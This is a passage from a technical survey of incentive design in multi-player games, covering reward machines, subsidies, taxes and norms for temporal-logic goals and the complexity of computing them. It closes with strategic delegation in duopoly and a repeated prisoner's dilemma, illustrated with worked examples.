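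The same method works in general if the game states record the last moves and the budget is large enough. Take any play $\pi$ that ends in a cycle, and let $h_i(\pi)$ again be the highest punishment value that player $i$ could reach by departing from it. Call a payment "large" if it exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest player weights in the game. The machine follows three rules.

1. While everyone follows $\pi$, it tops up each player's average to slightly more than $h_i(\pi)$.
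2. If one player departs alone, it never pays that player again. It makes a large payment in every step to each of the others, for as long as that player keeps carrying out its part of the punishment.
3. If several players depart in the same step, it never pays them again and makes a large payment to each of the others in every step.

No equilibrium can include a departure. If several players departed together, any one of them would do better by staying on the plan and collecting the large payments. If one player departed alone, the others would punish it to keep their own large payments, so it would get at most $h_i(\pi)$. Staying on the plan would give it more than that, or a large payment if another player departed later. Therefore $\pi$ is the only equilibrium outcome, and it costs the designer barely more than the minimum needed to make $\pi$ stable.

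It follows that in these games

$$\sup_{\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{worstNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}) = \sup_{\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{bestNE}(\mathcal{G} \dagger \mathcal{M}).$$

The designer can guarantee a value almost as high as the best it could hope for. This also suggests repairing the published procedure by comparing the *best* value of the auxiliary game with the worst value of the original. For games with visible moves and a large enough budget, the repaired procedure is correct up to the chosen precision, and the $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ bound holds. In other games, its "no" answers are still reliable, because a machine's worst equilibrium is never worth more than its best.

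Its "yes" answers may be wrong if the machine can pay only one player. In the stag hunt, the best equilibrium under such a machine is worth 4, but no such machine can raise the worst one above 0. The construction can also fail if the budget is too small for the large payments, or if hidden moves prevent the machine from detecting who deviated. It is unclear whether an algorithm exists for these cases. With a single player, the first rule is enough because there are no other players to protect or hire.

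### Games left without an equilibrium

A statement about every equilibrium is automatically true if no equilibrium exists. Brice calls this danger the "temptation of chaos". In his example, the leader controls nothing and always receives 0, but because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, the leader's strategy counts as guaranteeing more than 1 under the usual definition.

In Brice's turn-taking mean-payoff games, a Nash equilibrium always exists, so only subgame-perfect equilibria can fail to exist. He notes, however, that a leader with infinite memory can create a game with no Nash equilibrium. For example, a machine with infinitely many states could give a robot an average reward of $k/(k+1)$ for starting work after exactly $k$ steps, and nothing if it never starts. For any $k$, starting one step later gives a higher average, so the robot has no best response. In simultaneous games,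 even a finite machine can eliminate every Nash equilibrium by giving the players the rewards of matching pennies.

Gutierrez and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring at least one equilibrium. Najib and Perelli rely on their convention that a game without an equilibrium is worth the designer's lowest weight. But the convention also applies to the original game, where it can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies forever, and the winner of each round earns 1. The designer earns 10 in every round and 0 in the initial state, which the play visits only once. Every play is worth 10 to the designer, but the game has no equilibrium, so the convention sets its value at 0. A machine that pays each round's loser 1 makes both players indifferent, so every play becomes an equilibrium worth 9. This counts as a strong improvement of 9, although the designer's payoff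 has fallen from 10 to 9.

Brice's remedy is to use approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. He takes the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which such responses exist and requires the guarantee to hold for all of them. He proves that checking this for subgame-perfect responses in mean-payoff games is $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete. In the coin game, the smallest $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, achieved when each player wins half the rounds. The designer's value is then 10 without the machine and 9 with it, as it should be.

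The convention also does not specify what players do in a part of the game where no equilibrium exists. In the proof of NP-hardness, the machine removes the bad outcome by making A and B play matching pennies there. If A and B may randomise, each can toss a fair coin, and neither can gain by switching. The bad outcome is then an equilibrium again, and the designer now pays 1 per step for it, so the designer's worst value falls from 0 to −1. The promise to lone stag hunters doesn't have this weakness, because a hunter can secure 2 per round even against a partner who randomises.

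### Making the desired equilibrium strict

A designer could also tell the players which equilibrium it wants and make departures from it less rewarding. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for Markov games that last a fixed number of steps and may have random transitions. The designer cannot change the transitions but can choose all the rewards, positive or negative, within a bound.

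An equilibrium is strict if any player who departs from it alone does worse, rather than just no better. McMahan and colleagues propose that the designer publicly recommend such an equilibrium. The players can check that it is strict, and a rational player who expects the others to follow it will follow it too. Because the designer names the target behaviour in advance, the designer does not need to search through the other equilibria. McMahan and colleagues give near-linear-time algorithms for deciding whether rewards can make a given behaviour strict, and linear programmes for finding the best such rewards.

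A strict equilibrium may not be the only equilibrium, however. If two hunters meet only once, hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium, because switching to hare reduces a hunter's payoff from 2 to 1. Hunting hare together is also strict, because switching to stag reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. A recommendation to hunt stag works only if each hunter believes the other will follow it. McMahan and colleagues cite other work that makes the target the only equilibrium. Some of it alters the data the players use to learn the game, and some applies only to games in which the players have opposite interests.

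In games with long-run average payoffs, a single departure does not by itself lower a player's payoff, so a plan can be strict only if departures have lasting consequences. The machine with three rules permanently stops paying a player who departs and pays the others to punish that player. The small top-up above $h_i(\pi)$ makes the plan strict, and the promise of large payments after a departure makes it unique. That promise requires a large budget, but the designer never has to make these payments if the players reach an equilibrium. A designer who is confident that the players will trust its recommendation can leave the promise out if they are willing to punish a departure without being paid.

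## Taxes and subsidies for goals stated in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the requirement that the delivery robot never enter the corridor under repair. A designer who values plays by their long-run average cannot express it, because a single visit leaves the average unchanged. Researchers have designed incentives for such goals in three models, which differ in who has the goal and in what the designer may change.

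### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes an infinite play. It starts from simple facts about the current state, such as $r$ for "the robot is in corridor $r$". It combines them with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "implies" ($\to$) and four temporal operators:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
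- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or later.
- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

Here are three formulas for the delivery robot, which carries goods from $t$ to $m$ through corridor $l$ or $r$:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\neg r$ | The robot never enters $r$ |
| $\mathbf{G}(l \to \mathbf{X}m)$ | The robot never turns back in $l$ |
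| $\mathbf{GF}m$ | The robot delivers again and again, forever |

The play that repeats $t, l, m$ satisfies all three. A robot that delivers once through $r$ and then repeats $t, l, m$ forever violates only the first.

Many results concern a simpler part of LTL called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1". Its formulas have the form

$$(\mathbf{GF}\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\psi_m) \to (\mathbf{GF}\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\varphi_n),$$

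where each $\psi$ and $\varphi$ describes a single state. If every condition on the left keeps recurring, every condition on the right must too. $\mathbf{GF}m$ fits this form, and so does the goal that the two robots on the grid eventually stop colliding, which is $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{collision} \to \mathbf{GF}\,\text{false}$. $\mathbf{G}\neg r$ does not, because the truth of a GR(1) formula never depends on how a play begins.

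### Subsidies for players who maximise an average

In the subsidy model of Gutierrez and colleagues, the players maximise their mean payoffs and only the designer has a logical goal. The designer may add fixed rewards for each player and state, as long as their total stays within a budget.

Because these subsidies are memoryless, they cannot always secure a safety goal such as $\mathbf{G}\neg r$, as Gutierrez and colleagues note. Whatever the subsidy, the delivery robot can make one trip through $r$ and then follow its best route forever, and its average is the same as if it had never entered $r$. A reward machine with two states solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 at $m$ until the robot first enters $r$, and nothing afterwards. A robot that ever enters $r$ then averages 0, while one that stays out can average 1/3, so every equilibrium satisfies $\mathbf{G}\neg r$.

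The restriction to memoryless subsidies does make the search finite. If $k$ is the number of players times the number of states, the number of subsidies within a budget of $\beta$ is

$$\binom{\beta + k}{\beta}.$$

With two players, ten states and a budget of 5, there are 53,130.

Gutierrez and colleagues extend the threshold procedure of Ummels and Wojtczak to decide whether some subsidy makes the formula true in some equilibrium. They guess a subsidy along with the punishment plans, then look for a path that also satisfies the formula.

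For LTL, this last step needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which places the problem in the class PSPACE. For GR(1), linear programmes are enough. A play satisfies a GR(1) formula if it eventually stops meeting one of the conditions on the left, or if it meets all those on the right infinitely often. One programme per left-hand condition looks for a cycle that avoids it, and another looks for a cycle that meets every right-hand condition. (A computer must solve them separately for each part of the graph whose states can all reach one another. Otherwise a solution could combine loops that no single play can keep visiting.)

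The journal version gives the following results. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Question | LTL | GR(1), some equilibrium | GR(1), every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a suitable subsidy within the budget? | PSPACE | NP | $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ |
| What is the smallest sufficient budget? | FPSPACE | $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}}$ |
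| Is $b$ the smallest sufficient budget? | PSPACE | $\mathrm{D}^{\mathrm{P}}$ | $\mathrm{D}_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ |
| Is the cheapest subsidy unique? | PSPACE | $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ | $\mathrm{P}^{\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}}$ |
| Can a subsidy also secure a given level of welfare? | PSPACE | NP | $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ |

FPSPACE is the version of PSPACE for problems with a numerical answer. A problem in $\mathrm{D}^{\mathrm{P}}$ combines an NP question with a coNP question. Here the NP question is whether $b$ is enough, and the coNP question is whether every smaller budget fails. $\mathrm{D}_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ is defined the same way, with $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ and $\Pi_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ in place of NP and coNP.

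For LTL goals, the complexity class is the same whether the designer wants one good equilibrium or only good ones, because checking the formula already takes so much computation that the extra requirement does not raise the class. GR(1) formulas take little computation to check, so the extra requirement does raise the class.

The printed algorithm for "every equilibrium" needs a correction. Consider a stag hunt where the budget is 0 and the goal is that both hunters hunt stag together again and again. The correct answer is "no", because hunting hare forever is an equilibrium. But the algorithm guesses the punishment plans, and it may guess that each hunter "punishes" the other by always hunting stag. Each target payoff is then 2, which only joint stag hunting reaches, so the algorithm answers "yes". A correct version must compute the true punishment values and check every combination of targets.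 This needs only polynomial memory, and the proof for GR(1) already covers every combination, so both completeness results stand.

### Adding the players' welfare

A designer may also care how well the players do. Gutierrez and colleagues measure this by utilitarian welfare, the sum of the players' mean payoffs, and by egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off player.

The two robots on the grid illustrate the second. Suppose each move costs the second robot 2 units of energy instead of 1. On a shortest route it then averages $(3 - 4)/2 = -1/2$, while the first robot still averages 1/2. If payoffs represent energy, the second robot will run out, even though utilitarian welfare is 0, which looks harmless. The subsidy that pays each robot 1 for using its own middle square raises their averages to 1 and 0. Egalitarian welfare is then 0, so neither robot runs out of energy in the long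 run.

According to the table, adding a welfare threshold doesn't make the problems harder, but the proofs use a different condition from the definition. The definition requires *every* equilibrium under the subsidy to reach the threshold, while the procedure in the proof for the "some equilibrium" case searches for *one* equilibrium that satisfies the formula and reaches it. In the stag hunt without payments, joint stag hunting has a utilitarian welfare of 4 and joint hare hunting has 2. For a threshold of 4, the answer is therefore "no" under the definition but "yes" under the procedure.

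Under the definition as written, the LTL problems are still in PSPACE and the "every equilibrium" problem for GR(1) is still in $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$. The "some equilibrium" problem for GR(1) is also in $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$, but nobody has shown that it is in NP.

### Taxes for players with goals of their own

In the taxation model of Hyland and colleagues, each player has an LTL goal and pays costs that depend on the state and everyone's actions. A player cares first about its goal and only then about its average cost. The designer also has an LTL goal and may add any non-negative tax to the costs.

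A utility function puts the goal first. If $C_i$ is player $i$'s average cost and $c_i^*$ is the highest cost it can face in one step, its utility is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} 1 + c_i^* - C_i & \text{if the play satisfies player } i\text{'s goal,} \\ -C_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Reaching the goal is therefore worth at least 1, and missing it is worth at most 0. For this to hold under a tax, $c_i^*$ has to include the tax. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) adds this correction to the original definition. Suppose all actions are free, so $c_i^*$ is 0 before the tax, and the designer taxes a player 5 per step for pursuing its goal. If $c_i^*$ stayed at 0, reaching the goal would be worth $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$, and the player would give up. With $c_i^* = 5$, reaching it is worth 1.

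No tax can therefore turn a player away from a goal it can reach. If the delivery robot's goal is to inspect corridor $r$ again and again, no tax can keep it out of $r$. The designer can still influence the choices that a goal leaves open. In an example from Hyland and colleagues, two robots in an orchard have only one goal, which is never to crash. All actions are free, so the robots may pick apples or drive around aimlessly. Taxes can make aimless driving more expensive than picking apples.

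Hyland distinguishes hard deviations from a plan, in which a player reaches a goal it was missing, from soft deviations, which don't change whether the player reaches its goal. A hard deviation is worthwhile whatever the taxes, but whether a soft deviation is worthwhile depends on them.

As a result, every equilibrium under a tax is also an equilibrium of the same game with all costs set to 0. But in a game that already has costs, a tax can make every action equally expensive and so restore equilibria that those costs had ruled out.

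The designer can achieve its goal in some equilibrium exactly when the cost-free game already has an equilibrium that satisfies that goal. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The corresponding subsidy problem is only PSPACE-complete, because its players have no logical goals of their own.

### A tax that remembers

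A static tax is a single table of charges, whereas a dynamic tax uses a finite-state machine with one such table for each state.

The game that Hyland and colleagues use to show the advantage of dynamic taxes has four states and two facts, $p$ and $q$:

| State | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | False | False |
| $s_1$ | True | True |
| $s_2$ | True | False |
| $s_3$ | False | True |

Both players want $\mathbf{GF}p$, so they need to visit $s_1$ or $s_2$ infinitely often. The designer wants $p$ and $q$ to always have the same truth value, so the play must never enter $s_2$ or $s_3$.

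No static tax makes every equilibrium satisfy the designer's goal. The players could enter $s_2$ once and then alternate between $s_0$ and $s_1$ forever. Both would reach their goals, and their average costs would be the same as if they had never entered $s_2$. This is because, as Hyland proves in general, only the taxes on the cycle in which a play ends affect the players' utilities.

A dynamic tax can charge for a past mistake forever:

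| Machine state | Tax on each player per step | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| No violation yet | 0 | Moves on when the play enters $s_2$ or $s_3$ |
| Violation | $c^* + 1$ | Never |

Here $c^*$ is the highest cost in the untaxed game. After a violation, each player's average cost is at least $c^* + 1$; otherwise it is at most $c^*$. For any play with a violation, some player can change its own strategy so that the play avoids $s_2$ and $s_3$ and still satisfies $\mathbf{GF}p$. That player gains, so the original play was not an equilibrium. Alternating between $s_0$ and $s_1$ remains an equilibrium, and neither player pays tax in it.

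### When taxes can remove every bad equilibrium

Hyland and colleagues show that a dynamic tax can make every equilibrium good, with at least one equilibrium left, exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Some equilibrium of the cost-free game satisfies the designer's goal.
2. A dynamic tax can eliminate all the cost-free equilibria that violate it.

To eliminate an equilibrium, a tax must give some player a reason to deviate from it. The player must be able to deviate without sacrificing its goal, and the deviation must change the play, because the tax depends only on the play.

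For a finite set of bad equilibria, the designer can assign each one a player's deviation, drawn as an arrow from the equilibrium to the resulting play. The tax must make the player prefer the play at the end of the arrow to the one at its start. This is possible unless one player's arrows form a loop, because that player would have to prefer, for example, play B to play A and also A to B. A loop that combines two players' arrows is not a problem, since one can prefer B while the other prefers A.

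The arrows have to connect plays. The 2023 paper draws them between strategies, which makes its condition wrong because different strategies can produce the same play. Suppose a one-player game has two possible plays, A and B, that both satisfy the player's goal. An arrow from one strategy for A to one for B, and another from a second strategy for B to a second one for A, do not form a loop of strategies. The printed condition therefore implies that a tax can eliminate both plays. This is impossible because, under any tax, one play is at least as good for the player as the other.

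For one-shot games where the designer sees only part of what happens, Hyland's dissertation connects the designer's observations instead, which closes the loophole. In one example, player 1 sets two switches and the designer sees only the first. The settings (on, off), (off, on) and (on, on) all satisfy player 1's goal. The designer cannot move the player both from (on, off) to (off, on) and from (off, on) to (on, on), because the first move requires paying more when the first switch is off and the second requires paying more when it is on.

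The infinite games usually have infinitely many bad equilibria, so the loop condition applies only if the players' strategies are limited, for example by a bound on their memory. Without a limit, the designer may need a tax machine with infinitely many states. The problem of making every equilibrium good is 2EXPTIME-hard, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is even harder.

### Goals with degrees of success

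*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a language, LTL[$\mathcal{F}$], that replaces true and false with numbers. Each basic fact has a value between −1 and 1 in each state. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ is the lowest value that $\varphi$ takes during the play, and $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ is the highest. The $\mathcal{F}$ stands for a set of additional functions, such as subtraction or a comparison of two values.

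Each player tries to maximise the value of its own formula. The designer may reset certain values, such as tax rates, in steps of a fixed size. A static scheme sets these values based on the current state, while a dynamic scheme sets them based on the whole history.

The running example has two firms and a village on a river. In each round, each firm either treats its waste water and earns a profit of 0.2, or discharges it untreated and earns 0.4. Contamination rises by one unit if both firms discharge untreated water, stays the same if only one does, and falls if both treat their water. Once contamination reaches $k$ units, the river is ruined for good. The village can use the river or switch to another source.

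Firm $a$ wants to maximise $\mathbf{G}(u_a - t_a)$, its net profit in its worst round, where $u_a$ is its profit and $t_a$ is its tax. The regulator sets the two taxes in steps of 0.2 and wants the water to stay perfectly clean. Without taxes, it is an equilibrium for both firms to discharge in every round, which ruins the river after $k$ rounds.

The printed numbers need a small adjustment. Both firms have a profit of 0 in the initial state, which $\mathbf{G}$ includes, so an untaxed firm's worst profit is 0 whatever it does. The example works as intended if the firms count profits only from the first round.

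A tax of 0.4 on discharging is then enough. A taxed firm nets 0 in a round when it discharges and 0.2 when it treats its water, so it always treats its water. A tax of 0.2 would leave the firm indifferent between the two. Taxing one firm is enough to keep the river clean, since the other firm's discharge alone doesn't raise the contamination, but this is unfair to the taxed firm. Taxing both is fair but reduces profits more than necessary.

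Hyland and colleagues suggest a dynamic scheme that taxes the firms in alternate rounds. Each firm can then discharge in every other round and average 0.3. But the firms' formulas depend on the worst round, which is still worth 0.2, the same as if the regulator taxed both firms all the time. The regulator can therefore reward the firms for alternating only if their goals depend on averages.

### Verifying and finding incentives

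Hyland and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests a given scheme, from synthesis, which looks for one. In both cases, the designer's formula must reach a given value in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

| Problem | Some equilibrium | Every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a static or dynamic scheme | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Find a static scheme | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
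| Find a dynamic scheme | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

3EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in triply exponential time. In the proofs for dynamic schemes, the designer is an extra player whose moves are incentives, much as in Najib and Perelli's work. Each problem then becomes a formula in a logic that can refer to strategies. The complexity of checking such a formula rises by one exponential each time the formula switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

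The condition "there are a scheme and an equilibrium" switches once between "there exists" and "for all", because an equilibrium requires that no alternative strategy be better. The condition "there is a scheme such that every equilibrium is good" switches twice. This explains the 3EXPTIME upper bound, but nobody has shown that the problem requires that much time.

These figures may be less prohibitive in practice than they look. Verification is doubly exponential only in the length of the formulas, which are often short. Finding a scheme is also exponential in the precision of the incentives, but designers often choose coarse steps anyway, as central banks do with interest rates.

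In the "every equilibrium" problems, this model does not require an equilibrium to exist, unlike the subsidy and taxation models. A scheme that leaves the players with no equilibrium therefore counts as a success, a danger Brice calls the "temptation of chaos".

### One-player machines in the three models

A designer can restrict any of these schemes to a single player, but none of the models fully matches a one-player machine.

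| Model | What the players want | Can the incentive use memory? | One-player machines it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | High average payoff | No | Those with one state |
| Dynamic taxes | Own LTL goal, then low average cost | Yes | All, if the players' goals are trivial |
| LTL[$\mathcal{F}$] incentives | High value of own formula | Yes | Only for players who don't maximise averages |

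The entry for taxes relies on converting subsidies into taxes. Suppose a machine with a budget of $\beta$ pays player 1 an amount $p$ in some step. A tax machine can charge player 1 the amount $\beta - p$ instead. This lowers the player's average by $\beta$ whatever the player does, so its preferences stay the same. The equilibria also stay the same if no player has a goal that could override the tax. But the money now goes to the designer, so the conversion does not preserve the designer's payoff.

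LTL[$\mathcal{F}$] cannot express a long-run average. In a given game, a formula has only finitely many possible values, because it combines finitely many numbers in finitely many ways. But the robot's average payoff can take infinitely many values (1/3, 1/6, 1/9 and so on).

### Forbidding actions instead of pricing them

In this literature, a norm is a rule that prohibits or encourages certain actions. A dynamic norm can disable an action at some points in a play and allow it at others. Researchers have studied how to compute dynamic norms that make a temporal-logic formula true. Hyland and colleagues contrast these norms with their taxes, which leave every action available.

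The difference between taxes and norms matters most when a player's goal conflicts with the designer's. If a robot's goal is to inspect corridor $r$ again and again, no tax will keep it out, but a norm that closes $r$ will.

A norm can also create an equilibrium where a tax cannot. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies. One wants the coins to match infinitely often, and the other wants them to stop matching eventually. With deterministic strategies, whichever player is failing can change strategy and succeed, so there is no equilibrium, and no tax will produce one. If a norm forbids the second player from showing tails, the first player can show heads forever, and the second cannot stop the coins from matching.

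Norms, however, require an authority that can block actions, and there may be no such authority in cases such as London's road traffic. Some researchers instead model norms as rules with penalties for violations, which makes them more like taxes.

If the designer can program some of the players, it may not need prices or prohibitions. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) studies whether a team has one joint strategy that both satisfies a temporal formula and guarantees a given average payoff, whatever the other players do. In the main example, two warehouse robots have to serve two loading bays again and again while other traffic may block their aisle. A delivery adds 4 to its bay's payoff, and a blockage subtracts 1 from both bays' payoffs and delays the robots by a step.

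If the robots alternate between the bays and the traffic blocks them whenever it can, each bay earns $4 - 2 = 2$ every six steps, an average of 1/3. No strategy can guarantee both bays a higher average. To alternate, the robots need two states of memory, which record the bay they served last. When the payoff requirement covers only one average, deciding whether a team has such a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as with no payoff requirement.

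### Software for checking equilibria

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, is a tool for games in which every player has an LTL goal. It checks whether a formula holds in some or in every Nash equilibrium. A tax can achieve the designer's goal in some equilibrium exactly when that goal holds in some equilibrium of the cost-free game, so EVE can be used to settle this taxation question directly. Gutierrez and colleagues propose extending EVE to design subsidies. PRISM-games covers games with random transitions, where the players maximise probabilities or expected rewards instead of pursuing LTL goals with certainty.

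## Choosing the rewards of one's own agent as a commitment

A designer may also have a stake in the game through one of its players. For example, the owner of a firm wants the firm to make money and can choose what to reward its manager for. The owner is then a designer with a one-player machine, and values outcomes by the profit that player earns. Rewarding the manager for something other than profit can benefit the owner if rivals can see the reward, because their response may raise the firm's profit by more than the manager's distorted choices lower it. Economists call this strategic delegation.

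The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that extortionists use thugs and sadists because such people will carry out threats that their employers might not. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), a reprint of a 1985 article by Vickers, applies the idea to a monopolist that faces a possible entrant. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight it. Once the entrant has arrived, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so a threat to fight is not credible. But if the entrant can see that the monopolist's owner has hired a manager who prefers to fight, it stays out.

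### Two firms and their managers

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies a two-stage game between two firms. The owners first choose how to reward their managers. The managers, who know both contracts, then choose how much to produce, which makes the second stage a Cournot duopoly.

Suppose price minus unit cost equals 12 minus total output, so firm 1 earns a profit of $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. A manager who maximises this profit produces $(12 - q_2)/2$. If both managers do so, each firm produces 4 units and earns $4 \times 4 = 16$.

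If firm 1's owner visibly adds a reward of 3 per unit sold, its manager maximises $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2) + 3q_1$ and therefore produces $(15 - q_2)/2$. The rival manager expects this and cuts back, so outputs become 6 and 3. The margin per unit falls to 3, and profits are 18 and 9 before the managers' pay. Firm 1's profit of 18 is the most it could earn by publicly fixing its output before the rival chose.

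The rival's owner can do the same. If it offers its manager $r$ per unit, the best reward for firm 1's owner to offer is $3 - r/4$. Neither owner therefore wants to change its reward when both offer 2.4.

| Reward per unit | Outputs | Profits before managers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 and 0 | 5.6 and 3.2 | 17.92 and 10.24 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

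Each owner does better by offering the reward of 2.4, whether or not the other owner offers it, but both would be better off if neither offered it. Customers gain because the margin falls from 4 to 2.4.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, the rewards need not cost the owner much. Managers have no stake in the firm beyond their pay, so only the relative weights matter. A manager who gets 0.01 for each unit of profit and 0.03 for each unit sold makes the same choices as one who gets 1 and 3. The owner can also lower the fixed salary until total pay just matches what the manager could earn elsewhere. Najib and Perelli's players, by contrast, already care about their own weights, and the designer cannot charge them for anything. The designer would have to pay the full 3 per unit. For 6 units, that is 18, the firm's entire profit.

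The influence on rivals fades when there are many firms. With $n$ firms, the equilibrium reward in this example is $12(n-1)/(n^2+1)$ per unit, which is 1.07 for ten firms and 0.12 for a hundred. A monopolist rewards profit alone because it has no rivals to influence.

If firms compete in prices rather than quantities, the best distortion has the opposite sign. Suppose the firms sell different products, and each firm's unit sales equal 33 minus twice its own margin plus its rival's margin. Profit-maximising managers choose a margin of 11, sell 22 units and earn 242. In the owners' equilibrium, each owner charges its manager 1.5 per unit sold, which makes the manager less eager to undercut. Margins rise to 12, sales fall to 21 and each firm earns 252. Both owners now gain from delegation, at their customers' expense. The results differ because a rival responds to higher output by producing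 less, but to a higher price by raising its own.

### When a distorted objective pays

The duopoly result holds more generally. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some degree of distortion benefits that player. Their argument separates the distortion's direct effect, through the player's own actions, from its indirect effect, through the actions of others.

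In the duopoly, let the reward be $s$ per unit. If the rival kept its output at 4, firm 1 would earn $16 - s^2/4$. When the rival responds, firm 1 earns

$$16 + \tfrac{4}{3}s - \tfrac{2}{9}s^2.$$

For $s = 0.3$, the direct effect is a loss of about 0.02, but the total effect is a gain of 0.38. Near the best action, a small deviation causes almost no loss, while the rival's response is roughly proportional to the distortion.

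The theorem applies to games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. It compares a distorted player with an undistorted one while the rival stays undistorted, so it does not imply that everyone gains when everyone distorts. It also does not establish which direction of distortion helps, and in a game where a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite usually lowers it. Heifetz and colleagues, who are mainly interested in evolution, conclude that if more successful types multiply, a population will not converge to people who simply maximise their own payoffs.

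The theorem's "almost every" leaves out some important games. If two players have exactly opposed interests, no visible distortion helps, because the rival always responds in the way that is worst for the owner, and an undistorted agent already gets the most possible against such a response. The theorem also doesn't cover games with a few separate actions, where a small reward may change nothing.

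### Rewarding an agent for copying

The prisoner's dilemma is a game of that kind. Each player cooperates or defects, with these payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, the rival defects whatever the agent's reward is, so distorting the agent's objective cannot help the owner. In the repeated game, the rival cares how the agent will respond later, and a reward machine with memory can affect that response.

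Rewarding the agent for every cooperative move, regardless of what the rival does, encourages the rival to defect. With a reward of 2 per cooperative move, there is an equilibrium in which the agent always cooperates and the rival always defects. The agent averages 0 from the game plus 2 in rewards, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. The rival averages 4, and the owner gets 0 from the game, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

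Suppose instead that the machine remembers the rival's last move and gives the agent 2 for copying it. The agent's total for the current round is then as follows.

| Rival's last move | Rival's current move | Agent's total if it cooperates | Agent's total if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
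| Defected | Defects | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Copying is better in every row, so even an agent that looks only one round ahead will copy. Any reward above 1 would have this effect, because the agent never gains more than 1 by defecting.

A rival that faces a copying agent gives up 1 by cooperating now and gains 3 from the agent's cooperation in the next round. It therefore does best by always cooperating, unless it values the next round at less than a third of the present one. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in which the owner and the rival both average 3 and the agent collects its reward in every round. Patient players could sustain cooperation without the reward by threatening to retaliate, but the reward gives even an impatient agent an incentive to retaliate and to forgive.

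Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If both players always defect, the agent is copying its rival and so earns its reward in every round. The rival has no reason to cooperate if it expects the agent to keep defecting. This equilibrium is even subgame-perfect when the players care only about their long-run average rewards.

Giving the agent a different reward would not solve the problem, for the same reason that paying one hunter could not fix the stag hunt. The agent can threaten to defect forever, which deters a defecting rival from cooperating, so there is always an equilibrium in which the owner's average payoff is at most 1.

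An owner can achieve with an instruction what it cannot achieve with a reward. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits a player to a strategy. If the owner could irreversibly instruct the agent to copy, every best response by the rival would end in permanent cooperation, and the owner would be sure of 3. But the owner would have to anticipate everything the agent will encounter. Fershtman and Judd assume that demand or costs are uncertain when the owners write the contracts. This gives the owners a reason to use rewards, because a manager with a fixed output target could not respond to what it learns later.

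### What the rival has to know and believe

The owner gains only if the rival sees the reward, expects it to stay in force and expects the agent to pursue it. If the rival in the duopoly ignores the reward of 3 per unit, it produces 4 units as before. The rewarded manager then produces $(15 - 4)/2 = 5.5$, and the owner earns 13.75 instead of the 16 it would earn without the reward.

Announcing a reward is not enough if the contract is secret. Suppose the rival believes the announcement and produces only 3 units. The owner could then raise its profit from 18 to $4.5 \times 4.5 = 20.25$ by secretly cancelling the reward and having its manager produce 4.5 units. A rival that understands this will not believe the announcement, and both firms will return to producing 4 units each.

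*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) proves that unobserved contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as motivating effort and sharing risk, and that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, contract terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent to a way of playing.

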